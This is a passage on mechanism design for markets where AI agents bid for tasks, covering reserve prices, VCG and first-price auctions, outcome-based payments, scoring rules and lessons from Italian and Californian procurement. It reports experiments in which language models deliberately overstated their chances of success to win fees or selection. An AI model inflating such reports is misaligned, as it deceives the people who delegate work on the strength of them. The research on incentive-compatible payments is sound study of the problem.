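Suppose a task is worth 1 to the buyer and only one agent bids, with a cost equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer announces a reserve price of r and pays it if the agent accepts. The agent accepts with probability r, and the buyer then gains 1 − r, so the buyer's expected gain is r(1 − r). This is highest at r = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. With a reserve price of 1, the agent would always accept and the buyer would gain nothing.

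Myerson derived the general rule for sales. For procurement, it replaces each agent's cost with a "virtual cost":

c + F(c)/f(c)

Here F(c) is the probability that the agent's cost is at most c, and f(c) is the probability density at c. The extra term arises because a buyer willing to pay enough for a high-cost agent must also pay more when the agent's cost turns out to be low. The buyer should purchase only if the virtual cost is no more than the task's value. For costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the virtual cost is 2c, so the best reserve price is half the task's value. If the task is worth 2 or more, the buyer should accept any bid up to 1, which excludes nobody.

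Riley and Samuelson (1981) showed that the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. However, the buyer benefits less from it when there are more bidders. For a task worth 1 under the second-price rule, a reserve price of 0.5 raises the buyer's expected gain from 0.333 to 0.417 with two bidders, but only from 0.667 to 0.672 with five.

The reserve price also leaves some worthwhile tasks undone. With two bidders, both costs exceed 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the task then goes undone even though some agent could have done it for less than it was worth. With five bidders, this happens only 3% of the time. A platform with many independent bidders therefore gains little from fine-tuning the reserve price, but one with two or three should set it more carefully. If the buyer misjudges the distribution of costs, it will set the wrong reserve price and gain less, but honest bidding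 will still be in the agents' interest.

### Many tasks at once

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment extends the second-price rule to many tasks. Each agent reports its cost for each task, and the buyer chooses the assignment with the lowest total reported cost. The buyer then pays each agent the lowest total cost possible without that agent, minus the other agents' costs in the chosen assignment.

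Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, can each do one of two tasks:

| Agent | Cost of task 1 | Cost of task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | $2 | $7 |
| Q | $3 | $4 |
| R | $6 | $6 |

The cheapest assignment gives task 1 to P for $2 and task 2 to Q for $4, a total cost of $6. Without P, the lowest total is $9, with Q on task 1 and R on task 2. P receives that total minus Q's cost in the cheapest assignment, which is $9 − $4 = $5. Without Q, the lowest total is $8, so Q receives $8 − $2 = $6.

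If P claims that task 1 would cost it $4, it still gets the task and receives $5. If it claims $6, the buyer can get the work done for less without P, and P loses a profit of $3. In general, an agent's profit equals the lowest total cost without it minus the true total cost of the chosen assignment. The agent can't influence the first amount, and honest reporting makes the second as small as possible. With a single task, the VCG payment is the highest cost an agent could report and still be selected (*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, 2026).

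To get honest reports here, the buyer pays $11 for work that costs $6. Vickrey had already called a similar scheme "far too expensive" in public funds when a state agency used it to trade with many buyers and sellers.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows*, found a similar gap for linked tasks, where a provider can work more cheaply if it has already processed the previous step. In one simulation, the cheapest assignment cost 1.26, but truthful payments for it came to 2.53. When they ranked providers by virtual cost instead, the average payment fell to 1.84, but the cost of the work rose to 1.45 because the cheapest providers didn't always get it. Like a reserve price, this ranking saved the buyer money by accepting some waste.

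The rule also requires extra computation, because the buyer has to solve the assignment problem once with all the agents and again without each winner. With 50 winners, that means solving 51 problems. Simple matching problems are quick to solve, but problems with linked tasks can be much harder. Using a shortcut that finds a nearly optimal assignment can remove the incentive to be honest, because an agent might then gain by lying to steer the shortcut toward a better result.

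In *IEMAS*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a VCG system that matches many requests to many language-model agents with a fast, exact method. But they assumed that agents report their costs honestly and studied only whether clients would lie. Their system therefore shows that the computation is manageable, but not how well VCG payments would work with providers that inflate their costs.

### The case for first-price auctions

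Given these expenses, a buyer might prefer to pay the winner what it asks. The winner can check its payment without trusting anyone, and it can't lose money if it estimated its cost correctly and asked for at least that much. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports that first-price auctions worked for assembling multi-step jobs, where an earlier design based on Vickrey's rule had needed an awkward construction to keep payments in balance. Second-price and VCG auctions are also vulnerable to joint bidding.

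The main objection is that shading can send work to the wrong agent. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, asked how much value this could waste. In their market, a user offers a reward for a good response, and agents bid for the right to provide it. An agent's value for the job is its expected reward minus its cost. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, does the work and collects the reward.

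Trivedi and colleagues measured efficiency by the price of anarchy, which is the value an auction produces in its worst equilibrium divided by the most it could have produced. Earlier work had shown that a first-price auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value. If the agents' values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%).

They proved that close competition improves the general guarantee. If at least two agents always have values of at least a fraction α of the average best value, the auction achieves at least

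(1 − 1/e) + α/e

This is about 82% with α = 0.5 and about 96% with α = 0.9. A strong runner-up prevents the winner from bidding very low, so little value can be lost.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the competition is unreliable. If two agents reach 90% of the average best value, but only 90% of the time, the guarantee falls back to 63%. With four such agents it is 74%, and with 16 it is 84%.

Simulated markets did much better than these worst cases. Trivedi and colleagues had 110 language models compete for more than 30,000 test questions, and the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, compared with 89.4% from sending each type of question to the model that was best at that type. The auction lost more, about 5%, when one strong general model faced three weak specialists. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%.

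These figures are probably optimistic for real agents. The simulated bidders knew their own estimated chance of answering each question correctly, which MarketBench's models were poor at judging. They also played equilibrium strategies, and real agents may bid quite differently. The figures also measure total value produced, so they don't show that the platform would earn as much as under another rule.

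When the best bidder has no close competitor, the platform can supply one. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the platform enter an in-house model, announce the model's value for each job and bid exactly that amount. This bid works as a reserve price. If the model is worth half as much as the best bidder on average, the guarantee is again about 82%, whereas an outside rival would have to reach that level on every job. The scheme requires the platform to bid honestly, and agents may doubt that it does if it profits when its own model wins.

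### Why procurement needs a cap on bids

In *At What Cost?*, Palazzotto and Cristi (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They proved that a first-price procurement auction, where the lowest bidder wins and receives its bid, has no efficiency guarantee if agents may ask any price.

For example, suppose two agents have costs of $1 and $3, and neither ever asks for less than $1,000. The $1 agent chooses its price at random, asking more than b with probability 997/(b − 3) for any b of at least $1,000. If the $3 agent asks b, its expected profit is (b − 3) × 997/(b − 3) = $997, so every price from $1,000 up is equally good for it. Asking less than $1,000 would reduce its profit. The $3 agent can randomize in the same way, asking more than b with probability 999/(b − 1), to make the $1 agent indifferent too.

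At such prices, a $2 difference in cost hardly matters, so each agent wins about half the time. The winner's average cost is about $2, twice the cheaper agent's cost of $1. If the second agent's cost were $199 instead of $3, and both agents asked for high enough prices, the average would approach $100. Adding more low-cost agents doesn't rule out such equilibria.

A buyer who would refuse to pay $1,000 for a $1 job because it could do the job itself for less already has a price cap, even if it hasn't announced one. The earlier first-price formula also relied on the buyer's refusal to pay more than 1. Without that limit, every agent could add C/(1 − c)^(n − 1) to its bid, for any positive C, and none would gain by bidding differently. With one rival and C = 1, the agent with a cost of 0.4 would ask for 2.37 instead of 0.70.

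The two papers are consistent because their agents face different limits. Suppose a job carries an expected reward of $10 and costs an agent $2. Trivedi and colleagues studied a market where agents bid for the right to do the job, which is worth $8 to this agent. They allow no negative bids and assume that agents never bid more than their value, so the agent bids between $0 and $8. Even if it bids $0, it can't expect to receive more than the $10 reward. In uncapped procurement, the same agent could ask for $12, which would be like bidding −$2 for the right to do the job.

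If the buyer refuses all bids above the highest possible cost, the two kinds of auction become equivalent. An agent's value is then the cap minus its cost, and the 86.5% guarantee for independent values applies. Suppose costs range from $1 to $5. An agent with a cost of $1 saves $4 compared with the cap, and shading can waste at most 13.5% of that, or $0.54. So the winner's average cost can be at most 1.54 times the lowest. For a highest cost R times the lowest, Palazzotto and Cristi give the bound as

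1 + (R − 1)/e²

A lower cap can do better if the buyer can get the work done another way for no more than the top of the cost range. The buyer then rejects some agents it should have hired, but the agents it hires have less room to bid above their costs. The table shows the worst-case ratio of the work's average cost to the lowest cost.

| Range of costs | No cap | Cap at the highest cost | Best lower cap |
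|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $5 | 5 | 1.54 | 1.36, with a cap of $3.67 |
| $1 to $20 | 20 | 3.57 | 2.13, with a cap of $9.37 |
| $1 to $100 | 100 | 14.4 | 4.14, with a cap of $24.18 |

For wide ranges, the best cap is roughly e√R times the lowest cost, and the worst case grows only as √R/e. Palazzotto and Cristi also proved that, under a mild condition, random and secret caps could improve on the best fixed cap by at most a constant factor.

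A buyer needs to know only the range of costs to set this cap, while Myerson's reserve price requires the whole distribution. The cap is therefore more practical for a new agent market with few past jobs to learn from. A platform's in-house model could serve as the fallback and do the job whenever every bid is above the cap.

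## Paying by outcome so that honest success estimates pay

Under the second-price rule, honesty is no longer an agent's best strategy once agents report their chances of success as well as their costs. B won the job and received $2.50 by claiming a 0.95 chance of success instead of its real 0.5. If it had claimed to be certain, it would have received $3 and kept the money even if it failed.

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, explained why the usual formula fails. An agent's cost affects only the agent, but its chance of success affects what the buyer gets from the job. The buyer has to use the agent's claimed chance of success to estimate its own gain, and if the payment rises with that estimate, every agent does best by claiming it is certain to succeed.

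### Deliberate overstatement by a language model

The models in the calibration tests had nothing to gain by exaggerating, so their errors were presumably not deliberate. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested for deliberate overstatement by telling a language model its true chance of success before each task. The model then reported high or low confidence to a user, who either paid it a fee to attempt the task or did the work herself. The model kept the fee even if it failed. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

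Arghal and colleagues proved that an agent's concern for its reputation can't keep it fully honest in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without losing her trust.

The user can't simply discount the claims either. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's reports destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating. About 71% of that loss came from information that the reports no longer contained, which the user could not recover even by understanding the agent's strategy. Removing the reason to exaggerate is therefore better than correcting for exaggeration afterwards.

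### A reward for success and a charge for failure

Paying only for success doesn't remove an agent's reason to overstate its chance of success. Suppose the buyer picks the agent with the highest success estimate and pays it $5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, B would expect to receive $2.50 for work that costs it $1, so it would still claim to be certain of success.

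Porter and colleagues instead make the winner pay for the opportunity that the buyer gave up by choosing it. Let V be the value of the task and H the highest surplus that any losing agent reported, or zero if none reported a positive one. The agent with the highest reported surplus wins. It receives V − H if it succeeds and pays H if it fails. An agent with cost c and success probability p therefore expects to earn

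p(V − H) − (1 − p)H − c = (pV − c) − H

This is the agent's true surplus minus the best losing surplus, H. The agent's own report doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects only whether the agent wins. Winning is profitable if the agent's true surplus is above H and unprofitable if it is below H. An honest agent wins only when its surplus is at least H.

In the example, the task is worth $10, and the true surpluses are $7 for A, $6.50 for C and $4 for B. The table shows what each agent could expect from winning if the other two were honest.

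| Winner | If it succeeds | If it fails | Expected profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reporting honestly | Receives $3.50 | Pays $6.50 | $0.50 |
| B, claiming a 0.95 chance | Receives $3 | Pays $7 | −$3.00 |
| C, claiming a cost of $2 | Receives $3 | Pays $7 | −$0.50 |

B and C would each lose exactly as much as their lies reduce the expected surplus. Giving the job to B instead of A reduces it by $3, so B's expected loss is $3.

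The buyer bears no risk, because it gains $6.50 whether or not A succeeds. If A succeeds, the buyer pays $3.50 for work worth $10, and if A fails, the buyer gets no work but collects $6.50 from A. In effect, A buys the job for $6.50 and collects $10 if the work succeeds. Trivedi's team studied a first-price version of this idea, in which agents bid for the right to do a job.

The buyer could ask each agent for a single price b, without asking for a success estimate. The winner would receive the price if it succeeds and pay $10 minus the price if it fails. An agent breaks even at b = c + (1 − p) × $10, which is $3 for A, $3.50 for C and $6 for B. If the lowest price wins and the second-lowest sets the terms, A receives $3.50 if it succeeds and pays $6.50 if it fails, as before.

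The rule gives agents a reason to report their surplus honestly, but not the cost and chance of success that make it up. If A reported a cost of $1 and a chance of 0.8, its reported surplus would still be $7 and nothing else would change.

An agent might also take the job and skip the work. Agent A would save $2 but would then certainly pay $6.50. Porter and colleagues argue that their rule generally discourages this on independent tasks, because an agent profits only by adding to the total surplus.

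Honest estimates are harder to secure when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a job worth $20 needs two agents to work in turn, each with a cost of $1 and a 0.5 chance of success, and the buyer's best alternative has a surplus of $1. Under the extended rule, the second agent receives $18 if the whole job succeeds and pays $2 otherwise, for an expected profit of $2.50. But if the first agent is lying and has no chance of success, the second agent pays $2 every time. The second agent would do better to claim that it has no chance either, so that the buyer chooses the alternative. Honesty is still each agent's best choice when the others are honest, but it may not be when they lie.

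### Using other agents' reports about a bidder

An agent may sincerely believe it does good work while its customers disagree. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) therefore let every agent estimate every other agent's chance of success, and had the buyer combine the estimates. They found that Porter's rule no longer guarantees honesty when estimates are combined this way.

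In the paper's example, two agents, here called D and E, can do a job worth $1 at no cost, and the buyer averages their estimates.

| | D's estimate | E's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that D succeeds | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance that E succeeds | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

E should win. But if D claims that E has no chance, E's average falls to 0.3 and D wins. The buyer leaves out D's reports when it calculates D's charge, so the charge is based only on E's modest estimate of itself and comes to 60 cents. D expects to collect 70 cents, so it expects to profit by 10 cents from its false claim about E.

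Ramchurn and colleagues solved this by also basing the losers' payments on the result. If the winner succeeds, each loser receives the value of the job minus the winner's reported cost, and if the winner fails, each loser pays that cost. Every agent also pays a charge that its own reports can't affect. Each agent's expected profit is then the expected surplus of the whole job minus its charge, so D earns more if E gets the job.

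The buyer may pay heavily for this. With a charge of 60 cents, D and E each receive 40 cents if the job succeeds and pay 60 cents if it fails. E succeeds 80% of the time, so the buyer expects to pay them 40 cents in total for work worth 80 cents on average. But if some agents may have estimates as low as 0.3, the buyer must cut the charge to 30 cents so that they are sure to be willing to take part. It can then expect to pay up to $1 in total, more than the work is worth. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that the buyer might prefer to keep the higher charge and lose the weakest bidders. Losing agents would also have to pay when another agent fails, which many providers would probably refuse.

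### Paying for accurate estimates

A buyer may want the success estimate itself, for instance to decide whether to arrange a backup. It can then pay the agent for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, the kind of reward that developers use to train calibrated models. Suppose the agent reports r, and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The buyer could pay

1 − (r − y)²

dollars. An agent with a true chance of 0.60 expects 76 cents if it reports 0.60. If it is off by d in either direction, its expected payment falls by d², so reporting 0.71 costs it about 1.2 cents.

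That is enough if the agent cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecaster predicts rain. If the forecaster is related to the owner of the local banquet hall, a small payment for accuracy may not stop the forecaster from predicting rain.

Bidders have the same conflict of interest, because their estimates help decide who gets the job. Suppose an agent with a 0.60 chance of success needs to report 0.71 to win a job that would bring it $1. Exaggerating costs it 1.2 cents and earns it $1. To prevent this, the buyer would have to make the score payments more than 80 times larger, or 10,000 times larger if a report of 0.61 were enough to win. No fixed payment scale is large enough for every case, because the agent gets the full benefit of winning once its report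 crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to this conflict. For each of 200 web searches, six agents running on two Qwen models and one DeepSeek model found documents and estimated the chance that their results were relevant. The researchers kept the results and estimates fixed, then asked the agents for a final report under three sets of terms. Under the first, neutral set, the report had no consequences. Under the second, the two agents with the highest reports won a benefit. The third kept that benefit and added a payment for accuracy that every agent could earn.

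When selection depended on the report, average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with the neutral terms. Among agents whose original estimates were too low to win a place, 95.8% reported enough confidence to cross the cutoff. Adding the accuracy payment cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The neutral reports differed from the original estimates by 0.185 on average, so some of the change came from asking twice. But none of the neutral reports crossed the cutoff, so the crossings were very likely a response to the incentive.

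### Zhou's audited payment

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the benefit of being chosen from the accuracy payment. An agent that wins a $1 benefit by reporting 0.71 would get $1 less from the buyer, leaving only the score, and honesty would again be its best choice. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring, and propose a more elaborate payment:

−G − D + (z/ε) × [x × y + η × (1 − (r − y)²)]

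- G is the benefit that the agent gets from being selected, which the platform takes back.
- D is the value that the other agents lose because this agent takes part, calculated from their reports.
- x × y is the value of the agent's place if its work turns out to be good. An agent without a place has an x of zero.
- The last part is the accuracy score, with a weight of η.

The platform checks only a random share ε of the work, and z is 1 if it checks this agent's work and 0 if not. Dividing by ε keeps the average payment the same as if the platform had checked everything. With a single place worth V, the terms −D and x × y add up to V − H for a winner that succeeds and −H for one that fails, which is Porter's rule without the costs. The accuracy score gives agents a reason to report the exact probability.

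Suppose an agent has a true chance of 0.60, its best rival reports 0.70, and both the place and the benefit of selection are worth $1. The agent could expect the following:

| Payment | Reporting 0.60 and losing | Reporting 0.71 and winning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | $0.76 | $1.75 |
| Compensated score | $0.76 | $0.75 |
| Audited payment | $0.76 | $0.65 |

Under the compensated score, an agent loses about a cent by exaggerating, which it could easily miss if it calculated roughly. The audited payment raises this to 11 cents because the agent also bears the loss from displacing a better rival.

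Zhou and colleagues tested the three payments on the same language models, this time with a tool that listed the expected payoff of each allowed report but did not mark the best one.

| Payment | Average distance from original estimate | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Searches with the right selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
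| Audited payment | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both compensated payments worked far better than the accuracy score alone, but the simpler of the two led more often to the right selection, meaning the one that the original estimates would have produced.

Models also seem to exploit a bad rule more when they can see the payoffs. Under the accuracy score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 51.6% without it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that stated which factors had influenced their answers. When the options listed expected payoffs, the models almost always chose the report with the highest one, but they were much less likely to find the honest option when they had only a description of the rule. So honest reporting may depend on showing bidders the calculated payoffs. Zhou and colleagues did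 not test their own payment without the tool.

In simulations where a program chose the reports, the audited payment led to fewer wrong selections than the compensated score when the program's payoff calculations contained small random errors (11.2% against 18.6%). When the calculations were exact, both payments led to the right selection every time. The compensated score needed about eight times the weight to match the audited payment's error rate, which would also make the payments much more variable.

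Zhou and colleagues also simulated the diagnosis of 50 database faults, in which six specialist agents competed for two places. The selection met the benchmark's standard for success in 62.7% of cases under the accuracy score alone and 90.7% under the audited payment. With exact calculation, the compensated score led to the same selections as the audited payment.

Both schemes need audits that don't depend on the report. In the factor-explanation study's synthetic tests, understating was the best choice in about 40% of cases under two common scores when auditing was in proportion to the report. Honesty was always best when audits were independent of the report. Rare audits also make payments large and erratic, because they mean dividing by a small ε. When Zhou and colleagues cut the audit rate to 10%, payments varied 15 times as much for the web searches and 30 times as much for the database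 faults as they did with full audits. Nobody was audited in more than half of the rounds.

Either scheme would be hard to use unchanged in a task auction. Zhou's agents had finished their work before they reported, so the platform could check the losers' work too. In a task auction, the losers never do the job, so with six bidders, one winner and a 30% audit rate, the platform would have to pay for an average of 1.5 extra attempts per task just to score them. Scoring only the winner would make the score payment another benefit of winning. Porter's rule avoids this problem because it needs only the winner's result.

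### When the conditions fail

All of these payments require the buyer to know whether the task succeeded. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) applies Porter's rule to choosing among language models when the buyer's check makes mistakes. The winner's payment then depends on whether its answer passes the check, so agents do best to report their chance of passing instead of their chance of success.

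Suppose B's work passes the buyer's tests 95% of the time but is good only half the time, while the tests judge A and C correctly. B can truthfully report a 0.95 chance of passing. It wins, makes an average profit of $1.50, and leaves the buyer with an average gain of $2.50, the same as when B lied under the ordinary second-price rule.

Chen and colleagues proved that the buyer can't lose money on average if its check passes winners no more often, on average, than they truly succeed, or if the best losing surplus is large enough to cover the check's errors. The buyer also has to settle on the check before bidding starts. Rivals' bids may contain information about how the buyer will judge the work, which seems likely if the agents share a base model. If that information would shift an agent's estimate of its chance of passing by at most 2 percentage points, the agent can gain at most 20 cents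 by misreporting on a $10 task.

The buyer must also know what else an agent gains by winning. B expects to lose $3 by claiming a 0.95 chance of success, but if the job would improve its record and bring in $3.50 of later business, it expects to come out $0.50 ahead. B can win only by exaggerating its success estimate, because even a claimed cost of zero would give it a surplus of $5, less than A's. The buyer could subtract the benefit from the payment if it knew the amount, but a small error can lead it to choose the wrong agent. In Zhou's simulations, when the platform misjudged the benefit by 5%, the share of right selections fell from 100% to 46.5% under the audited payment and to about 15% under the compensated score. Boutilier suggests making the score steeper near the cutoff, where exaggeration is most tempting, and derives limits on how much agents would misreport if the buyer knows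 the benefit only roughly.

Agents must also be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. A's expected profit of 50 cents combines a 90% chance of gaining $1.50 with a 10% chance of losing $8.50. If A wanted an expected profit of at least $1 to take that risk, it would report a surplus of $6 instead of $7 by overstating its cost or understating its chance of success. C would then win with a surplus of $6.50, although A is the better choice. Some agents could not pay the $6.50 charge. Chen and colleagues suggest that each seller keep money in reserve for such charges, and *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) studies contracts that pay only on completion and never charge the agent.

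The stakes can be much lower if the buyer can verify costs afterwards, as a platform that meters its agents' token use might. Porter and colleagues propose repaying the winner's actual cost and adding a small share of the surplus it creates beyond the best alternative. With a 5% share, A would gain 7.5 cents if it succeeded and lose 42.5 cents if it failed. But B would expect to lose only 15 cents by overstating its chance, so even a small outside benefit could make the lie worthwhile. Under this version, honesty is an agent's best choice only if the other agents are honest too.

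Finally, the buyer must be able to afford the payments. With a single task, or several tasks with separate values, the buyer never pays more than the completed work is worth. But suppose two tasks are worth $3 if both are done and nothing otherwise, and each of two agents can do a different one for certain at no cost. If either agent were missing, the buyer would get nothing, so each agent receives the full $3, and the buyer pays $6 for work worth $3.

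Porter and colleagues proved that no rule can always avoid such losses while also keeping reports honest, agents willing to take part and the assignment efficient. If the buyer capped the total at $3 and divided it according to the agents' claimed costs, each agent would have a reason to overstate its cost.

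## Dealing with bids below cost

Auction theorists usually leave bids below cost out of their models. Palazzotto and Cristi, for instance, assume that nobody makes such bids, because a winner paid less than its cost would lose money. This assumption is reasonable if the agent knows its cost, has to finish the job at the agreed price and gains nothing else by winning. Real bidders often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

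An underbid has several possible causes, and a platform usually needs a record of many jobs by the same agent to tell them apart.

| Cause | What the agent's record would show |
|---|---|
| Underestimated cost | Its cost forecasts are too low on test tasks as well as on the jobs it wins |
| Winner's curse | Its forecasts are right on average in tests but too low on the jobs it wins, especially when it has many rivals |
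| Gambling | It finishes jobs that turn out cheap and abandons the others, and it bids higher when it has to post a deposit |
| Low entry price | It asks for more money after winning, or does poorer work when the price is low |
| Deliberate subsidy | It finishes loss-making jobs properly and asks for nothing extra |

The winner's curse is harder to spot than ordinary underestimation because it affects agents whose estimates are right on average. Suppose five agents would each spend $1 on a task, and their separate estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0.50 to $1.50. The lowest estimate averages $0.67. If every agent bids its estimate under the first-price rule, the winner loses 33 cents on average. Under the second-price rule, the winner receives about $0.83 on average and loses 17 cents. With ten agents, the lowest estimate averages $0.59.

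The proof that honesty pays under the second-price rule assumed that each agent knew its own cost. Here, an agent could learn something about its cost from its rivals' bids, so it should add a margin to its estimate, with a larger margin when it has more rivals. The platform can help by publishing what similar tasks have cost.

### Bidders who can walk away

Some agents underbid because the buyer will bear part of the loss. For example, a job might cost either $1 or $5, with equal chances, and the agent finds out which before spending anything. An agent that always finishes needs at least $3 to break even on average. An agent that can abandon the job without penalty can bid $1.50 and do the work only if it costs $1. It wins the auction and makes 25 cents on average, but half the time the buyer gets no work.

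Economists call this limited liability, meaning that the bidder can lose only so much. According to *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013), Spulber (1990) argued that contracts differ from goods mainly because a contractor's costs can change after it bids. Firms that lose little by defaulting can then bid low and gamble that their costs will be low, and reliable firms cut their own prices to compete. *High Bids and Broke Winners* (Zheng, 2001) showed that limited liability can let the bidder with the least money win an auction. *Wild Bids* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2004) found that it also leads firms in financial trouble to bid more aggressively for contracts than healthy firms do.

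Limited liability also weakens the outcome-based payment. B expected to lose $3 by claiming a 0.95 chance of success, because it would owe $7 if it failed. If the buyer can't collect that $7, B spends $1 every time and receives $3 half the time, so it earns $0.50 on average by lying. A $1 deposit that B forfeits if it fails costs it $0.50 on average, which cancels the gain.

But a deposit that stops B may not stop others. An agent with the same 0.5 chance of success and a cost of only 10 cents would gain $1.40 by lying, so the deposit would have to be $2.80. Only the full $7 deters every agent that would do the job worse than A. A small deposit also costs the buyer money when everyone is honest. If A wins and can lose only $1, the buyer's expected gain falls from $6.50 to $5.95.

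Large deposits are hard on small honest providers. An agent like A needs $2 for its costs and $7 for the deposit, so a provider with $100 can run 11 jobs at once, compared with 33 if the deposit were $1. A provider that starts with $10 can take only one job, and has a 10% chance of ending it with $1.50. Borrowing $7 for a day at 20% a year costs less than half a cent, but a new provider has difficulty finding a lender. If deposits drive small bidders away, the buyer also loses competition. In the earlier example with evenly spread costs, going from five bidders to two doubled the average price.

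A performance bond can replace the cash. A third party promises to compensate the buyer if the contractor fails, and charges the contractor a fee. Decarolis reports that Italian contractors typically provided guarantees of 20% of the reserve price, while US federal law requires bonds for the full value of public works. A platform that has access to agents' records could act as their guarantor.

### Subsidized bids

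Suppose C can pay what it owes but, to gain customers or data, bids as if its cost were $2 instead of $3. It wins the jobs but loses an average of 50 cents on each. The buyer's expected gain rises from $6.50 to $7, so the buyer has no immediate reason to object.

The danger is that A gives up and leaves. C's only rival is then B, with a surplus of $4, so C can bid honestly and make $2.50 per job, enough to cover the losses on five subsidized jobs. The buyer's gain falls to $4. This plan fails if A returns when prices rise, and returning is probably much easier for a software agent than for a construction firm. But a provider that wants data can profit from bidding below cost even if its rivals stay. Before comparing prices, the buyer should therefore decide who may keep the job's data and who may train on it.

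### Throwing out the lowest bids

After a 1994 reform introduced first-price auctions for public works in Italy, unreliable contractors won contracts with very low bids. The government first demanded larger deposits from firms that won at unusually low prices. It later dropped this requirement and in 1998 settled on an average-bid auction, which automatically rejects the lowest prices.

Each firm offers a percentage discount on the reserve price. Suppose the ten offers are 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 25 and 40%.

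1. The rule sets aside the top and bottom tenth, here 40% and 10%, and averages the rest, which gives 17.1%.
2. It averages the remaining offers above that figure (18, 20 and 25%), which gives 21%.
3. The highest offer below 21% wins, so the contract goes to the firm that offered 20%.

This gives firms with low costs no reason to bid low. Decarolis showed that in equilibrium every firm asks for the full reserve price and the winner is random. In practice, firms tried to predict what the others would guess, and winning discounts in Turin clustered around 18%. Groups of firms could also manipulate the average. Decarolis later estimated, in *Comparing public procurement auctions* (2018), that average-bid auctions would lose at least 11 to 41% in efficiency compared with first-price auctions where the buyer checks the bids. A task auction that used the average-bid rule would often reject its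 most efficient agents.

### Lower prices and higher final bills in Turin

In early 2003, after a collusion case, the city and county of Turin replaced average-bid auctions with first-price auctions. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other Italian administrations from following. Decarolis could therefore compare Turin's contracts before and after the switch with those of similar administrations that kept the old rule. The comparison covered simple works, mostly roads, with reserve prices between €300,000 and €5 million.

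| Effect of the switch | City | County |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, in points of the reserve price | 12 to 14 higher | About 8 higher |
| Cost overrun, in points of the reserve price | 4 to 7 higher | About a third of the city's increase, possibly chance |
| Delay, in points of the contract's length | 19 to 39 higher | About a third of the city's increase, possibly chance |
| Time taken to choose a winner | 24 to 34 days longer | 35 to 59 days longer |

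The draft of Decarolis (2014) estimated that the city lost between a third and a half of its initial savings to later renegotiation. The published version raised the estimate to half or more.

Decarolis used the time taken to choose a winner as a rough measure of how carefully officials checked the bids. The county checked more by that measure, got a smaller discount and had fewer problems afterwards. This fits the theory, because firms that expect a check have less reason to bid recklessly. But the two administrations being compared also differed in other ways, such as the county's tighter budget. The increases in overruns and delays also lost statistical significance in some tests, so the evidence that prices fell is stronger than the evidence that performance declined.

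Even after overruns, the switch saved about 8% of the reserve price, or €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. Decarolis estimated that the engineers' extra checking cost at most about €19,000, which small administrations found harder to afford. Italy banned average-bid auctions for contracts above €1 million from late 2008. It allowed them again in 2011, after Milan complained of delays and small administrations said they lacked the staff to check bids.

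### When the job itself changes

A contractor may also collect extra money because the buyer described the job badly. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, studied highway paving in California. Firms bid a unit price for each item, such as asphalt or sidewalk, and the state multiplies these prices by its estimates of the quantities. The lowest total wins, but the state pays for the quantities the firm actually uses.

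An earlier draft, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), gives an example of how firms could exploit this. The state expects a job to take 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, and a firm plans to bid $25 per ton and $9 per square yard. If the firm expects the job to take 30,000 tons and 7,000 square yards, it can bid $26.60 and $5 instead. Its total bid stays the same, but it will collect $20,000 more if its estimates are right.

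In the draft's 414 contracts, firms raised an item's price by only about a quarter of 1% when the item was going to run over by 10%. California can reject bids with strange unit prices and renegotiate the price of an item that runs over by more than 25%.

On average, the state paid $155,092 more than the winning bid. If the extra payments were pure profit, competition should have led firms to lower their bids by a dollar for every extra dollar they expected. For some types of change, they instead raised their bids by about $2. Bajari and colleagues concluded that the disruption and haggling caused by changes cost firms more than the extra payments bring in. In the published article, they put these costs at 7.5 to 14% of the winning bid, much more than firms' markups. A buyer who leaves a job vague therefore pays for it through higher bids.

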